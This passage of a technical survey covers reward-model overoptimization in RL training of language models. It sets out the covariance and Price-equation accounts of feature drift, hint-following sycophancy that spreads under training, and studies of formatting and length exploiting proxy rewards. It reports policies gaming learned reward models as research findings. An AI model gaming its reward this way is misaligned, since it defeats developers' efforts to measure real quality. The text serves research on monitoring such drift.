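|---|---|---|
| Headings and bold | 0.174 | 0.313 |
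| List markers | 0.028 | 0.044 |
| Both | 0.485 | 0.216 |

In these figures, removing list markers alone barely lowers the proxy score, but removing them after the headings lowers it by another 0.31. The drop from removing both is 2.4 times the sum of the two separate drops. A reward model seems to give higher scores to responses with some visible structure, and the kind of structure seems to matter less, so testing features one at a time can badly understate their combined effect. Part of the extra drop may have occurred because the joint deletion also merged the lines of each list into a paragraph.

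The gold column shows that a drop in proxy reward when a feature is removed does not by itself indicate exploitation. Deleting only the headings and bold text lowered gold reward more than proxy reward, so the proxy reward for them was, if anything, too low. Proxy reward fell more than gold reward only when all the formatting was removed.

A feature's measured effect on reward also depends on which policy wrote the responses being edited. When the team retrained one reward model to give more reward for list markers, the measured effect of the markers rose by 0.75 on responses from the starting policies but by only 0.44 on responses from policies that had already been through reinforcement learning. A measurement made before training may therefore no longer be accurate by step 600.

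Deletion does not work for length, because cutting even a random sentence also removes its content, and the test then measures the value of that content. Tone and expressed confidence can't simply be deleted either, because they depend on the wording of the whole response, and removing them means rewriting it.

To measure how reward varies with length, the rent study compares responses to the same prompt at the same step from three training runs that differ only in random seed. It subtracts the three-response average from each reward and each log length, then fits a slope relating the reward differences to the length differences. For a Qwen policy trained against a Qwen proxy, the slope was 0.17 for proxy reward and 0.06 for gold, so a response twice as long as another tended to score about 0.12 standard deviations higher on the proxy and 0.04 higher on gold. This is only a correlation, and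 part of it comes from the headings and lists that longer responses contain.

### Sampling error

A trajectory wobbles even when the policy stands still, because each response is a random draw. If a share p of n independent responses have a feature, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

In the follow-up study's policies, 3% of responses had a resource list and 39% had a closing summary. With 500 responses, the standard errors are 0.8 and 2.2 percentage points.

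The change between two checkpoints has error from both, so its standard error is larger by a factor of √2 if the samples are independent. Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as 2.8 of these standard errors, the size that a test at the usual 5% level would detect 80% of the time. That is 3.0 percentage points for the resource list and 8.6 for the summary. The 3.0 figure is a little too low because the error grows as the feature becomes more common, so resource lists would have to go from 3% to nearly 7%.

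Reusing the same prompts helps here as it does for gold reward. Some prompts invite a summary and others don't, and this variation largely cancels in the subtraction:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B)

If the results at the two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts (an invented figure), the variance of the change is half what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The remaining variance comes from randomness in the responses to each prompt, and sampling several responses per prompt reduces it.

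| Smallest detectable change, in points | Feature in 3% of responses | Feature in 39% of responses |
|---|---|---|
| 500 new prompts each time | 3.0 | 8.6 |
| Same 500 prompts | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| Same 500 prompts, 4 responses each | 1.1 | 3.1 |

The last row assumes that the feature becomes more common by the same amount on every prompt. Four responses to one prompt are also not independent. The usual remedy is to compute the error bar by resampling whole prompts, each with all its responses. In Kaplan's data, correlation among paraphrases of one question multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three.

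Averaging a feature over neighbouring checkpoints also reduces noise, and needs no new responses. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared two training runs on 500 programming tasks. The difference between them was 1.7 standard errors when he paired the tasks, and 3.5 when he also averaged each task's result over five consecutive checkpoints. In a live alarm with checkpoints every 10 steps, an average of the latest five lags the current policy by 20 steps.

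He also points out that a smooth curve on fixed prompts can be misleading. Its fluctuations reflect only the randomness of the responses, so they don't show how much the curve would change on a different set of 500 prompts.

A simple check on the whole procedure is to sample one checkpoint twice and compare the two samples as if they came from different checkpoints. Kaplan did this for 40 versions of his models. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of them, the number expected by chance.

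A sample of 500 responses is too small to track rare features. The rent study's rule for self-praise matched 0.3% of responses, or one or two in 500. Kaplan calculated that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent responses from each model.

### Comparing one feature with another

Surface features change together. Longer answers have room for more headings, and among responses to the same prompt, those with more headings tend to have more list markers. If answers double in length and the number of headings goes from 8 to 16, the length and heading detectors both register what may be a single change. Reporting headings per 100 words alongside the raw count shows this, because the rate stays the same.

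Correlated features can also move in opposite directions. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO and a reward penalty for each token. Responses got shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. A developer who plotted only length would have thought the run was improving. The paper recommends reporting length, confidence and sycophancy together, measured on the optimized policy's own responses, because tests of the reward model on a fixed set of responses cannot reveal this kind of substitution.

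Comparing features requires a common scale for tokens, headings and percentages. The follow-up study divides each change by the feature's standard deviation among responses to the same prompt, measured at the starting checkpoint. If length rises by 200 tokens with a baseline standard deviation of 160, and headings rise by 3 with a baseline standard deviation of 6, then length has moved by 1.25 standard deviations and headings by 0.5. The baseline has to stay fixed, for the same reason as with rewards. A feature that is absent at the start has a standard deviation of zero, so its scale has to come from another source.

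For features that are either present or absent, log-odds are often a better measure than percentages. The log-odds of a share p are log(p/(1 − p)). A rise from 3% to 6% and a rise from 39% to 42% are both 3 points, but the first roughly doubles the odds and adds 0.72 to the log-odds, while the second adds 0.12. Under steady pressure from the reward, log-odds tend to change at a steadier rate than percentages, which change slowly near 0% and 100% and faster in between.

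Converting the rates to log-odds adds no information. With 500 responses, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.26 at 3% and 0.09 at 39%, so the rare feature's log-odds change more but are also measured less precisely. At exactly 0% or 100% the log-odds are infinite, and the usual fix is to add 0.5 to both the number of responses with the feature and the number without it.

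## Why features drift: covariance with the reward

Surface features drift because reinforcement learning changes how often the policy gives each response. If responses with more headings tend to earn more reward than other responses to the same prompt, they become more common and the average number of headings rises. A short calculation gives both the speed of this rise and the point at which gold reward starts to fall.

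### The covariance law

Treat a training step as a reweighting of responses. The policy's new probability for response y to prompt x is

π_new(y|x) = π(y|x) · exp(η · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where η is a small step size and Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Theorists call this an exponential-weights step. When η is small, exp(η·r) is close to 1 + η·r, and Z(x) is close to 1 + η·r̄(x), where r̄(x) is the average reward on that prompt. The step therefore multiplies each response's probability by about 1 + η(r − r̄). Averaging a feature f with the new probabilities and subtracting the old average leaves

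change in the mean of f ≈ η · Cov_x(f, r)

where Cov_x is the within-prompt covariance, a measure of how strongly the feature and the reward vary together among responses to one prompt. Averaging this over prompts gives the movement of the trajectory.

Suppose the policy has four equally likely responses to a prompt, with 0, 4, 8 and 12 headings and rewards of −0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6. The covariance between heading count and reward is 1.6. With η = 0.05, the law gives a rise of 0.08 headings, and the exact calculation gives 0.0798.

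Training compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt. If reports tend to have many headings and high rewards, while jokes have few headings and low rewards, headings and reward will correlate strongly across the whole batch, but this correlation does not lead the model to use more headings.

A feature can become more common even if the reward model does not value it. Headings, for example, become more common if they merely accompany thorough answers that earn more reward. We cannot tell from their frequency across checkpoints alone whether the reward model values the headings themselves.

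The law only approximates real training. Each update changes weights that all responses share, so what the policy learns on one prompt also affects its responses to others. Algorithms also clip updates and reuse momentum from earlier steps.

### The Price equation

Biologists have an exact version of this law. George Price published it in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Let ω be a response's new probability divided by its old one, and let Δf be any change in the response's own feature value. Then

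change in the mean of f = Cov(ω, f) + E[ω · Δf]

The first term is selection, which changes how common each response is. The second is transmission, which changes the responses themselves. Mann explains in *The Price Equation Since Price* that the equation is usually read as splitting a change in a population's average into selection and other factors. Replacing ω with 1 + η(r − r̄) in the selection term gives the covariance law.

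Transmission matters in biology because offspring differ from their parents, but a response with eight headings has eight headings whichever checkpoint wrote it. For features of the text, then, Δf = 0 and selection accounts for the whole change. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) contrasts this with traits measured from a model's internal activity. A direction in that activity that represents flattery at one checkpoint may rotate by the next, so the same response can get a different score. An AI judge that changes during a run would cause a similar problem.

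Selection cannot create a feature that no response has. In practice, a language model gives almost every text at least a tiny probability, but training can only reinforce the responses it samples. *PRICE-RL*, an algorithm for designing biological sequences, therefore uses a different split, with one term for reweighting sequences the policy already produces and another for moving into new regions.

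### Rare features and log-odds

For a feature that is either present or absent, let p be the share of responses that have it and let D be its reward advantage, meaning the average reward of responses with the feature minus the average reward of those without it. The covariance is then

Cov(f, r) = p(1 − p)D

so p changes by about η·p(1 − p)D per step. The factor p(1 − p) is small near 0% and 100%, where responses to a prompt hardly differ from one another and training has little to choose between. A change of dp in the share changes the log-odds by dp/(p(1 − p)). The factor cancels, and the log-odds rise by η·D at every step for as long as D stays constant.

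The log-odds are −4.60 at 1%, −2.20 at 10% and 0 at 50%, so going from 1% to 10% takes about as long as going from 10% to 50%. If η·D is 0.02 per step, the first stage takes 120 steps and the second 110. On a plot of percentages, the feature rises by 9 points in the first stage and 40 in the second, so it seems to speed up even though η·D has not changed.

Rare features therefore take longer to detect. The table assumes η·D = 0.02 and a fresh sample of 500 responses at each checkpoint, and uses Kaplan's definition of the smallest detectable change.

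| Share at the start | Share at which the rise is detectable | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1.8% | 145 |
| 1% | 3.7% | 67 |
| 10% | 16% | 27 |
| 39% | 48% | 18 |

Under the same pressure, a feature that begins in 0.1% of responses takes eight times as long to show a clear rise as one that begins in 39%. Common features such as headings and lists can therefore give much earlier warnings than rare ones such as self-praise.

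The formula applies separately to each prompt. Suppose half of the prompts always get a closing summary and the other half never do. Then p(1 − p) is zero on every prompt, so the overall share stays at 50%, even though the formula would predict the fastest growth if applied to that overall share. Real prompts lie between these extremes, so the overall drift is slower than the average share suggests.

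For counts such as length or number of headings, the covariance with the reward equals the feature's within-prompt variance times the slope of reward on the feature. A feature that varies widely among responses to the same prompt will drift quickly even if each extra unit adds little reward.

### When gold reward turns

Gold reward is also a fixed score for each response, so the law applies to it too. Ignoring the KL penalty,

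change in gold reward ≈ η · Cov_x(gold, proxy)

Gold reward rises while its covariance with the proxy reward is positive, meaning that the responses the proxy prefers tend to be better by the gold standard. It falls when this covariance becomes negative. A surface feature changes according to its own covariance with the proxy reward, which can be positive from the first step.

Consider an invented policy whose responses vary in quality, q, and padding, f, independently of each other. The proxy reward is q + 0.5f and the gold reward is q − 0.4f. The two covariances are

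Cov(padding, proxy) = 0.5 · Var(f)

Cov(gold, proxy) = Var(q) − 0.2 · Var(f)

Suppose the variances in padding and quality both start at 1. The variance in padding stays at 1, while the variance in quality halves every 100 steps because weak answers become rarer. With η = 0.005, the run goes as follows.

| Step | Gain in padding | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in gold reward | Cov(gold, proxy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
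| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 1.01 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.28 | −0.14 |

Gold reward peaks near step 232. Padding rises at the same constant rate before and after the peak. An alarm set to go off at a 0.2 rise in padding would go off at step 80, about 150 steps before the peak.

The alarm would also go off at step 80 if readers did not mind padding, so that gold reward was simply q. The policy would write the same responses and get the same proxy scores, but gold reward would never fall. Measurements of the text and the proxy score cannot distinguish the two runs, because the runs differ only in how much readers value the padding. A feature alarm therefore depends on outside evidence that the proxy reward for the feature exceeds its value to readers.

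With a KL penalty, the training reward includes −β·log(π/π_ref), and the change in gold reward becomes

η · [Cov_x(gold, proxy) − β · Cov_x(gold, log(π/π_ref))]

The penalty works against the responses that training has made more common. If those are the better responses, gold reward peaks slightly sooner, and if they are the worse ones, it peaks later.

### Trait hitchhiking

Soubki and colleagues use the term trait hitchhiking for the spread or decline of a trait that the reward does not explicitly target. They began with a toy policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt, which was small enough for exact calculation. A hidden quality determined each action's reward, regardless of whether the action had the trait. They varied how common the trait was and how strongly it correlated with quality. Under GRPO, the trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when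 it was negative, and the Price equation reproduced the change in its frequency.

They then trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. In different runs the hint was correct 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the time, and a control run had no hints. Training lasted 100 updates, each with 16 new questions and 8 responses per question. They repeated every condition with three seeds.

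Sycophancy was measured by asking 512 test questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time, and comparing how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it and when it didn't. Models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint.

The law explains this. With four options, a model that cannot do the sum is right 25% of the time by guessing and 50% of the time by copying a hint that is right half the time, so copying has a positive reward advantage. Copying hints itself earns reward, rather than merely accompanying something else that does. The training reward targeted correct answers, and the policy learned to follow hints, which produced correct answers in training but failed on the test.

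The Price estimates closely matched the measured changes in sycophancy. This checks the measurement method more than it tests a prediction, because the equation is true by definition for any pair of checkpoints, and the researchers needed both checkpoints to calculate ω, which they did by scoring the old policy's responses under both policies. The match shows that a modest sample, two responses per question for each hint, is enough to estimate the terms.

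The covariance estimate might also help with early detection, because it is less noisy than comparing two fresh samples when the checkpoints are close together. For a feature found in 39% of 500 responses, the directly measured change between two independent samples has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points. If ω has a standard deviation of 0.1 (an invented figure), the covariance estimate has a standard error of about 0.2 points. This advantage shrinks as checkpoints move apart, and it may disappear for long responses, where small changes in each token's probability multiply into very unequal values of ω.

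The covariance gives the total change in a trait but not its cause. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the different training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and verifies it empirically across RL pipelines and models. The framework is meant to help developers identify the pressures behind misaligned traits and act on them.

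Separating causes is useful for surface features too. Covariances add, so if the training reward is a proxy score minus a length penalty minus a KL penalty, the drift in length is the sum of contributions from all three terms. A flat length trajectory could mean that the proxy score is uncorrelated with length, or that it increases strongly with length and the length penalty happens to cancel the effect.

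### Forecasting drift before a run

The covariance law also makes a prediction that researchers can test before training. Suppose two runs start from the same checkpoint and use different reward models. To first order, the difference between their feature trajectories is proportional to

Cov_x(f, r_new − r_old)

This calculation requires only responses from the checkpoint and their scores under both reward models. In the follow-up to their study of rent, Wang and colleagues computed such forecasts before training the policies.

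They needed reward models that differed in known ways, so they changed how strongly the models rewarded chosen features. For each of four features (headings and bold, list markers, closing summaries, and resource lists), they built about 600 pairs, each with a response and a copy without the feature. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the original proxy's score gap for a pair, Δ, into a probability that the full version is better. They trained a placebo reward model on these probabilities unchanged, and trained the treated reward models on the same pairs in the same order, but with a constant δ added to Δ for the chosen features. If Δ is 0.4 and δ is 4, for example, the target probability rises from 60% to 99%.

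Each of the eight treated reward models had a different combination of higher and lower rewards for surface features. On the policies' own responses, the reward for headings and bold rose or fell by 0.45 to 0.87 standard deviations. The team took six policies that had already been trained for 600 steps against the original proxy and trained each for another 200 steps against each of the nine reward models, making 54 runs.

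The main analysis excluded two treated models under a rule fixed in advance because their responses became far too long, with 48% and 30% hitting the length limit. The remaining six models, with four features each, gave 24 forecasts. Twenty of these had the same direction for every starting policy and are called stable.

The covariance forecast was compared with a forecast based on the deletion test. The second forecast combines the change in each feature's deletion effect (how much deleting the feature changes the reward) with the covariances between features. The two forecasts would agree if the reward model just added up the features' values. The explained shares below are fractions of the squared change at steps 160 to 200, relative to the placebo run.

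| | Covariance forecast | Deletion-price forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Stable directions correct, steps 20–30 | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Stable directions correct, steps 160–200 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Change explained, headings and bold | 71% | 87% |
| Change explained, list markers | 91% | 66% |
| Change explained, length | 84% | 7% |
| Change explained, all three | 82% | 50% |

Both methods predicted the direction of drift correctly, so direction is an easy test. The covariance forecast's advantage comes mostly from length, which has no deletion-based reward estimate. A reward model trained to value headings more also gave higher scores to the longer responses that contained them. The covariance includes this effect automatically, while a list of features measured by deletion leaves it out.

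The experiment also showed a clear case of hitchhiking. When the reward for headings rose, list markers increased by 0.27 standard deviations in the first 30 steps, as expected from their positive covariance with headings. But when the reward for list markers rose, headings fell by 0.12 standard deviations, apparently because the reward model treats the two as substitutes. Both side effects had faded by step 200, so a feature can rise early in a run because it covaries with a rewarded feature, then return to its earlier level.

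These percentages depend on one coefficient per feature, which the researchers fitted after the runs to convert covariance into an amount of change. In a stricter test, they kept the coefficients fixed and upgraded the reward model. The original proxy had been trained on 3,000 preference pairs. From three starting policies, they switched to Qwen reward models trained on 20,000 or 80,000 pairs, or to a Llama model trained on 20,000. The forecast got all seven stable directions right and explained 66% of the change.

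Under all three upgrades, formatting and length increased while gold reward rose and rent fell, so an alarm on either feature would have wrongly signaled overoptimization. The sizes of the changes were also not always close to the forecasts. With the Llama model, headings and bold rose 3.5 times as much as forecast, although the forecast was only 0.22 standard deviations.

The law also held under GRPO when the covariance was computed with the reward after GRPO had divided it by its spread within the prompt. On three starting policies, this version correctly predicted all 22 stable directions at step 200 and explained 75% of the change, compared with 55% for deletion prices.

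### The rent forecast and its reversal

Rent is a number assigned to each response, so it also has a covariance with the change in reward. We can use this covariance to forecast which reward model will lead to the most exploitation, without knowing which features the policy will use.

Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranking of the six treated models by change in rent had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the observed ranking (1 means the same order and −1 the opposite order). For gold reward, the correlation was 0.89. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation for rent had fallen to −0.77.

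The observed ranking at step 25 also had a correlation of −0.77 with the ranking at step 200, so staleness alone does not explain the forecasts' errors. In one treated model, with less reward for headings and more for list markers, rent was the lowest of the six early on, at 0.03 standard deviations below the placebo, and the highest at the end, at 0.23 above it. All six were within 0.03 of the placebo early on and the later changes were much larger, so a developer who compared these reward models in 30-step trial runs would have chosen badly.

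The late rise in rent matters for monitoring because surface features did not account for it. The researchers estimated how much rent accompanied each of the five tracked features (length and the four planted ones) and multiplied this by how far the feature had moved. At step 25, the resulting estimates ranked the six reward models almost correctly, with a correlation of 0.83. At step 200, the correlation was −0.71. Average rent had risen by 0.118 standard deviations, while the feature changes implied a fall of 0.011. A dashboard of these five features would have shown plenty of movement, but not the loss of gold reward that made up nearly all of the rise in rent.

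The late rise in rent did tend to be larger in treated models whose policies had built up more KL divergence beyond the placebo (correlation 0.89). Differences in the spread of rewards don't explain the reversal, because the ranking still reversed, from 1.00 to −0.60, when all the reward models started with the same spread. It also reversed under GRPO, from 0.89 to −0.83, so the choice of RL algorithm is a less likely explanation.

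The link with KL divergence was post hoc, and a follow-up test only partly supported it. The policies had moved furthest when the penalty on headings fell, so the researchers raised and lowered formatting penalties by equal amounts at three strengths of KL penalty. In all nine comparisons, the policy again moved further when the formatting penalty was lowered. But gold reward did not consistently fall as the policy moved further. Its correlation with the extra KL divergence was −0.35, and the researchers had required −0.5 or lower.

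None of the three real upgrades reversed. As forecast, rent fell most with the Qwen model trained on 80,000 pairs and least with the Llama model, both in the first 30 steps and at step 200. None of these upgrades lowered the price of headings, which fits the idea that lower prices cause reversals, but the ordering of three models is weak evidence.

The researchers also applied the forecast to 13 earlier modifications of the reward, including length penalties and random audits by a stronger judge. The forecast's correlation with the observed ranking was 0.91 to 0.99 for rent over the first 150 steps, but only 0.28 to 0.51 for gold reward. The researchers already knew the outcomes when they designed this calculation, so it is weaker evidence than the forecasts made in advance.

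### How long the pressure lasts

If nothing opposed it, a constant reward advantage would push a feature's log-odds up indefinitely. The KL penalty provides a growing counterforce. In the simplest model, a feature responds to a price change at time 0 by

change at time t = (Cov/β) · (1 − e^(−ηβt))

where Cov is its covariance with the change in reward. The initial slope is η·Cov, whatever the value of β. A stronger penalty makes the trajectory level off sooner and lower, but it does not slow the start. This is convenient for early detection, since the first steps of drift reflect the reward model more than the choice of penalty.

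Wang and colleagues tested this with 18 runs of 400 steps, raising the price of formatting at three values of β.

| β | Final change in formatting elements per response | Time constant, in steps | Initial change per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 7.4 | 42 | 0.150 |
| 0.005 | 6.0 | 28 | 0.122 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 17 | 0.137 |

The initial change showed no clear trend with β, as the model implies. Quadrupling β should have cut the final change to a quarter, but only roughly halved it. The features changed less than they would have under the KL penalty alone, as if something else in training also pulled the policy back towards its starting point. Finite step sizes or clipping could have this effect. In the later test, a similar pull appeared after penalty increases but not after penalty decreases.

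With a time constant of 28 steps, a feature completes 95% of its response in about 84 steps. In the 54 runs at the same β, headings also levelled off within about 50 steps when the reward for them increased, but most of the increase in exploitation of the reward model came after step 50. A feature levelling off therefore doesn't show that the policy has stopped exploiting the reward model.

The pressure on a feature can also change as the policy changes. The researchers recomputed the covariance of formatting with the change in reward at step 400. With a reward model trained to value formatting more, at β = 0.02, the covariance had fallen to 0.68 times its original value, about the same as in the placebo run. With a reward model trained to value formatting less, it had doubled at β = 0.02 and changed sign at β = 0.005. The sign change means that this reward model favoured formatting more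 than the placebo did on the new, longer responses. The researchers do not know why.

They therefore recommend recomputing the covariance at later checkpoints. This takes only about 16 responses per prompt and, for a surface feature, no gold reward. A developer watching a single run can use each feature's covariance with the proxy to predict which features the next steps will change, and how strongly, before the trajectories move. The evidence comes from a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, closely related reward models and runs of a few hundred steps, and it covers features that a program can delete cleanly. Flattery and expressed confidence also have covariances with the reward, but nobody has yet run the same test on them.

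## Feature drift in runs against learned reward models

The covariance law predicts which direction a feature will drift, but a useful warning also has to come at the right time. Testing this timing requires runs in which researchers measured features and gold reward at the same checkpoints. Few such runs exist, and the work that led to them began with studies of response length.

### How much of the reward gain was length

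Policies nearly always write longer responses after RLHF, and early researchers mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gain the added length explained. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies for 150 to 200 steps on three sets of preference data: WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (answers to technical questions) and RLCD (synthetic conversations).

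One study sorted responses from before and after training by length into bins 20 tokens wide, then compared the average reward within each bin. If a policy learns to write better responses of the same length, reward rises within the bins. If it only learns to write longer ones, its responses move from low-scoring bins to high-scoring bins, and the average reward within each bin stays the same.

| Data | Mean length before and after, in tokens | Gain in reward | Gain at equal length | Share of gain not due to length |
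|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

On WebGPT, longer responses accounted for almost all of the reward gain, leaving about 2% that length did not explain. That figure is rough because the trained policy wrote few responses as short as those from before training, so few length bins contained both. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept response lengths closer to those from before training, the share not explained by length was 15%. On Stack, responses were already near the length limit, so the policy had less reward to gain by writing more.

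The reward models favoured length much more than their training data did. The longer response was preferred in only 56 to 63% of the preference pairs. But among eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and reward was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Responses grew longer during RL, as correlations this strong would predict. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model for harmlessness. Its rewards had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and responses did not grow longer.

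Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. AI judges standing in for human annotators preferred the resulting policy to the starting one about as often as they preferred an ordinary RLHF policy to it: 56% against 58% on WebGPT, 59% against 58% on Stack, and 64% against 63% on RLCD. A preference for long answers among the judges can't fully explain this. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length averaged only 118 tokens, while the longest of eight responses from the starting policy averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy reached its target length by adding description.

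Length explained much of the reward, and some of that length may have been useful. Without a gold reward, the study could not show when longer responses would stop being better.

### Length as the reward, with gold reward alongside

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, supplied that second curve. They built proxy rewards from features they could compute. The simplest was the word count divided by 100. The second multiplied this by the share of three-word sequences that were distinct, which penalizes repetition. The third multiplied the result by a relevance score, a retrieval model's measure of the similarity between question and response. The last kept this formula for open-ended questions, but for questions with a fixed answer it dropped length and rewarded similarity to a reference answer.

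The policies trained for up to 5,000 steps on two datasets. Those trained on Anthropic-HH started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and those trained on AlpacaFarm started from an existing fine-tuned model. Every 500 steps, a 34-billion-parameter reward model scored each policy's responses to 805 prompts, and these scores served as the gold reward. The table shows the rank correlation between proxy and gold reward across checkpoints.

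| Proxy | Anthropic-HH data | AlpacaFarm data |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| Length, without repetition | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Length, without repetition, with relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Separate rule for questions with a fixed answer | 0.99 | 0.97 |

When length was the only reward, gold reward rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps, then fell steadily while proxy reward kept rising. Kim and Seo think this explains the favourable results of Singhal and colleagues, whose longest runs lasted 400 steps and may have ended before gold reward began to fall.

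Length was a leading indicator here only in a trivial sense. It was the reward, so it grew from the start, and gold reward went on rising for at least 1,000 steps. A developer who stopped the run as soon as responses got longer would have given up most of the improvement. The final policies show a similar problem:

| Policy | Mean length, in tokens | Repeated four-word sequences | Sentences relevant to the question |
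|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 126 | 5% | 86% |
| Trained on length | 351 | 32% | 77% |
| Trained on gold reward | 220 | 8% | 85% |

Training on the gold reward made responses 75% longer. Repetition and relevance distinguish the two trained policies better than length does, because they hardly changed in the policy trained on the gold reward. But these features were measured in finished policies, so the results don't show whether repetition rose before the gold reward began to fall.

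The gold model was also an incomplete measure of quality. On the AlpacaFarm data, training the policy on the gold model lowered its score on a benchmark of other language tasks from 35 to 17, and training on length lowered the score to 7.

### Learned proxies at matched accuracy

Kim and Seo chose the features that their proxies would reward. A developer using a learned reward model doesn't know in advance which features the model overrates. The rent study by Wang and colleagues (October 2026) is the most detailed record of what policies do when trained against a learned reward model, although its models are small.

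The policies and proxies came from three families of open models: Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 (about 1 billion each). All three starting policies were trained on the same 100,000 conversations. Each then generated two responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and 111,515 pairs of these responses were labelled using the average of the two gold models' scores. Every proxy was trained on pairs from this pool.

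With equal training data, the Qwen proxy was clearly more accurate than the others, scoring 86.6% on held-out pairs against 79.7% for Llama. Differences between runs might then have come from the proxies' accuracy rather than their particular biases, so the team trained the Qwen proxy on only 3,000 pairs and picked a Qwen and a Llama proxy that each scored 79.8%. They ran RL with three seeds for each of the four pairings of a Qwen or Llama policy with a Qwen or Llama proxy. They used OLMo only in the best-of-n experiments.

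In these runs, gold reward levelled off rather than falling sharply. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, and an exploratory run is consistent with this. With a fifth of the usual penalty, gold reward fell by 0.067 after its peak, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with a stronger penalty than usual. An alarm in runs like these would have to warn of a plateau, which has no sharp starting point.

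### Formatting and the gold plateau

The pairing of a Qwen policy with a Qwen proxy gives the best chance to set a feature beside the two rewards. The study gives these values, where excess rent is the rise in rent since the start of training:

| Step | Rewards, first seed | Formatting's share of excess rent, all seeds | Mean length, all seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 224 tokens |
| 50 | Capture index 0.07 | | |
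| 100 | | −20% | |
| 370 | Gold reward peaks | | |
| 600 | Capture index 0.39 | 35% | 420 tokens |

Wang and colleagues calculated the formatting share with the deletion test. They removed all headings, bold text and list markers, measured how much the rent fell, and divided that by the excess rent. The negative share at step 100 means that removing the formatting raised the rent, because the gold models rewarded formatting more than the proxy did. By step 600, the proxy rewarded it more than the gold models did.

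Gold reward rose from about 0.5 to 1.67 in these runs, so a capture index of 0.41 implies an excess rent of about 0.8 standard deviations. Formatting accounted for about 0.3 of that. The deletion figures from the follow-up by Wang and colleagues imply a similar contribution, with rent falling by 0.27 when all formatting is removed.

These values do not show whether formatting changed before the gold peak. A straight line from −20% at step 100 to 35% at step 600 would cross zero near step 280, about 90 steps before the peak, but the actual path may have been quite different. The share is also an average over three seeds, while the peak at step 370 comes from one of them. Formatting's share of rent can rise even if responses don't contain more headings, because the proxy may overrate the same headings more as the responses around them change, or the gold models may stop rewarding them. The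 excess rent was probably still small at step 100, so a slight effect could produce a large percentage.

The change of sign is more informative than the missing date. If the policy was adding headings around step 100, the increase indicated improvement by the gold standard. A developer counting headings would have seen the same kind of increase before and after it became exploitation. Best-of-n selection with the same models produced no formatting rent, so the policy learned this strategy during RL.

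Formatting accounted for much less of the excess rent in the other pairings, at 8% when the Llama policy trained against the Qwen proxy and at most 4% in either pairing with the Llama proxy. Lists of external resources accounted for about 5% in the pairings with the Llama proxy. Closing summaries had negative shares in three of the four pairings, which is why all eight deletion rules together account for a smaller share (30%) than formatting alone (35%) for the Qwen policy and Qwen proxy.

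### Length and the rent it leaves unexplained

Deleting headings barely shortens a response, so the team estimated the contribution of length separately. They compared seeds to estimate the slope of rent on log length, then multiplied that slope by the growth in log length over training. The last column of the table adds the two shares.

| Policy and proxy | Capture index | Mean length at steps 0 and 600 | Rent explained by deletion rules | Rent associated with length | Sum |
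|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Qwen | 0.41 | 224, 420 | 30% | 22% | 52% |
| Qwen, Llama | 0.43 | 218, 847 | 6% | 30% | 36% |
| Llama, Qwen | 0.61 | 224, 308 | 12% | 14% | 26% |
| Llama, Llama | 0.66 | 218, 553 | 9% | 22% | 31% |

These features therefore account for about a quarter to a half of excess rent. The true totals may be lower, because longer responses have more formatting, so the two estimates count some of the same rent twice.

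Growth in length was also a poor guide to the amount of exploitation. When the Qwen policy trained against the Llama proxy, responses nearly quadrupled in length, and 43% of the proxy gain had no matching gold gain. When the Llama policy trained against the Qwen proxy, responses grew by less than 40%, but 61% of the proxy gain was unmatched. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher unmatched share for Llama policies to a weaker starting policy, which left less real quality for RL to gain.

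Among responses to the same prompt, longer ones had slightly higher gold reward for Qwen but lower gold reward for Llama. The authors conjecture that the Qwen policies elaborated while the Llama policies padded, a difference that a word count doesn't capture.

### Length when the reward improves

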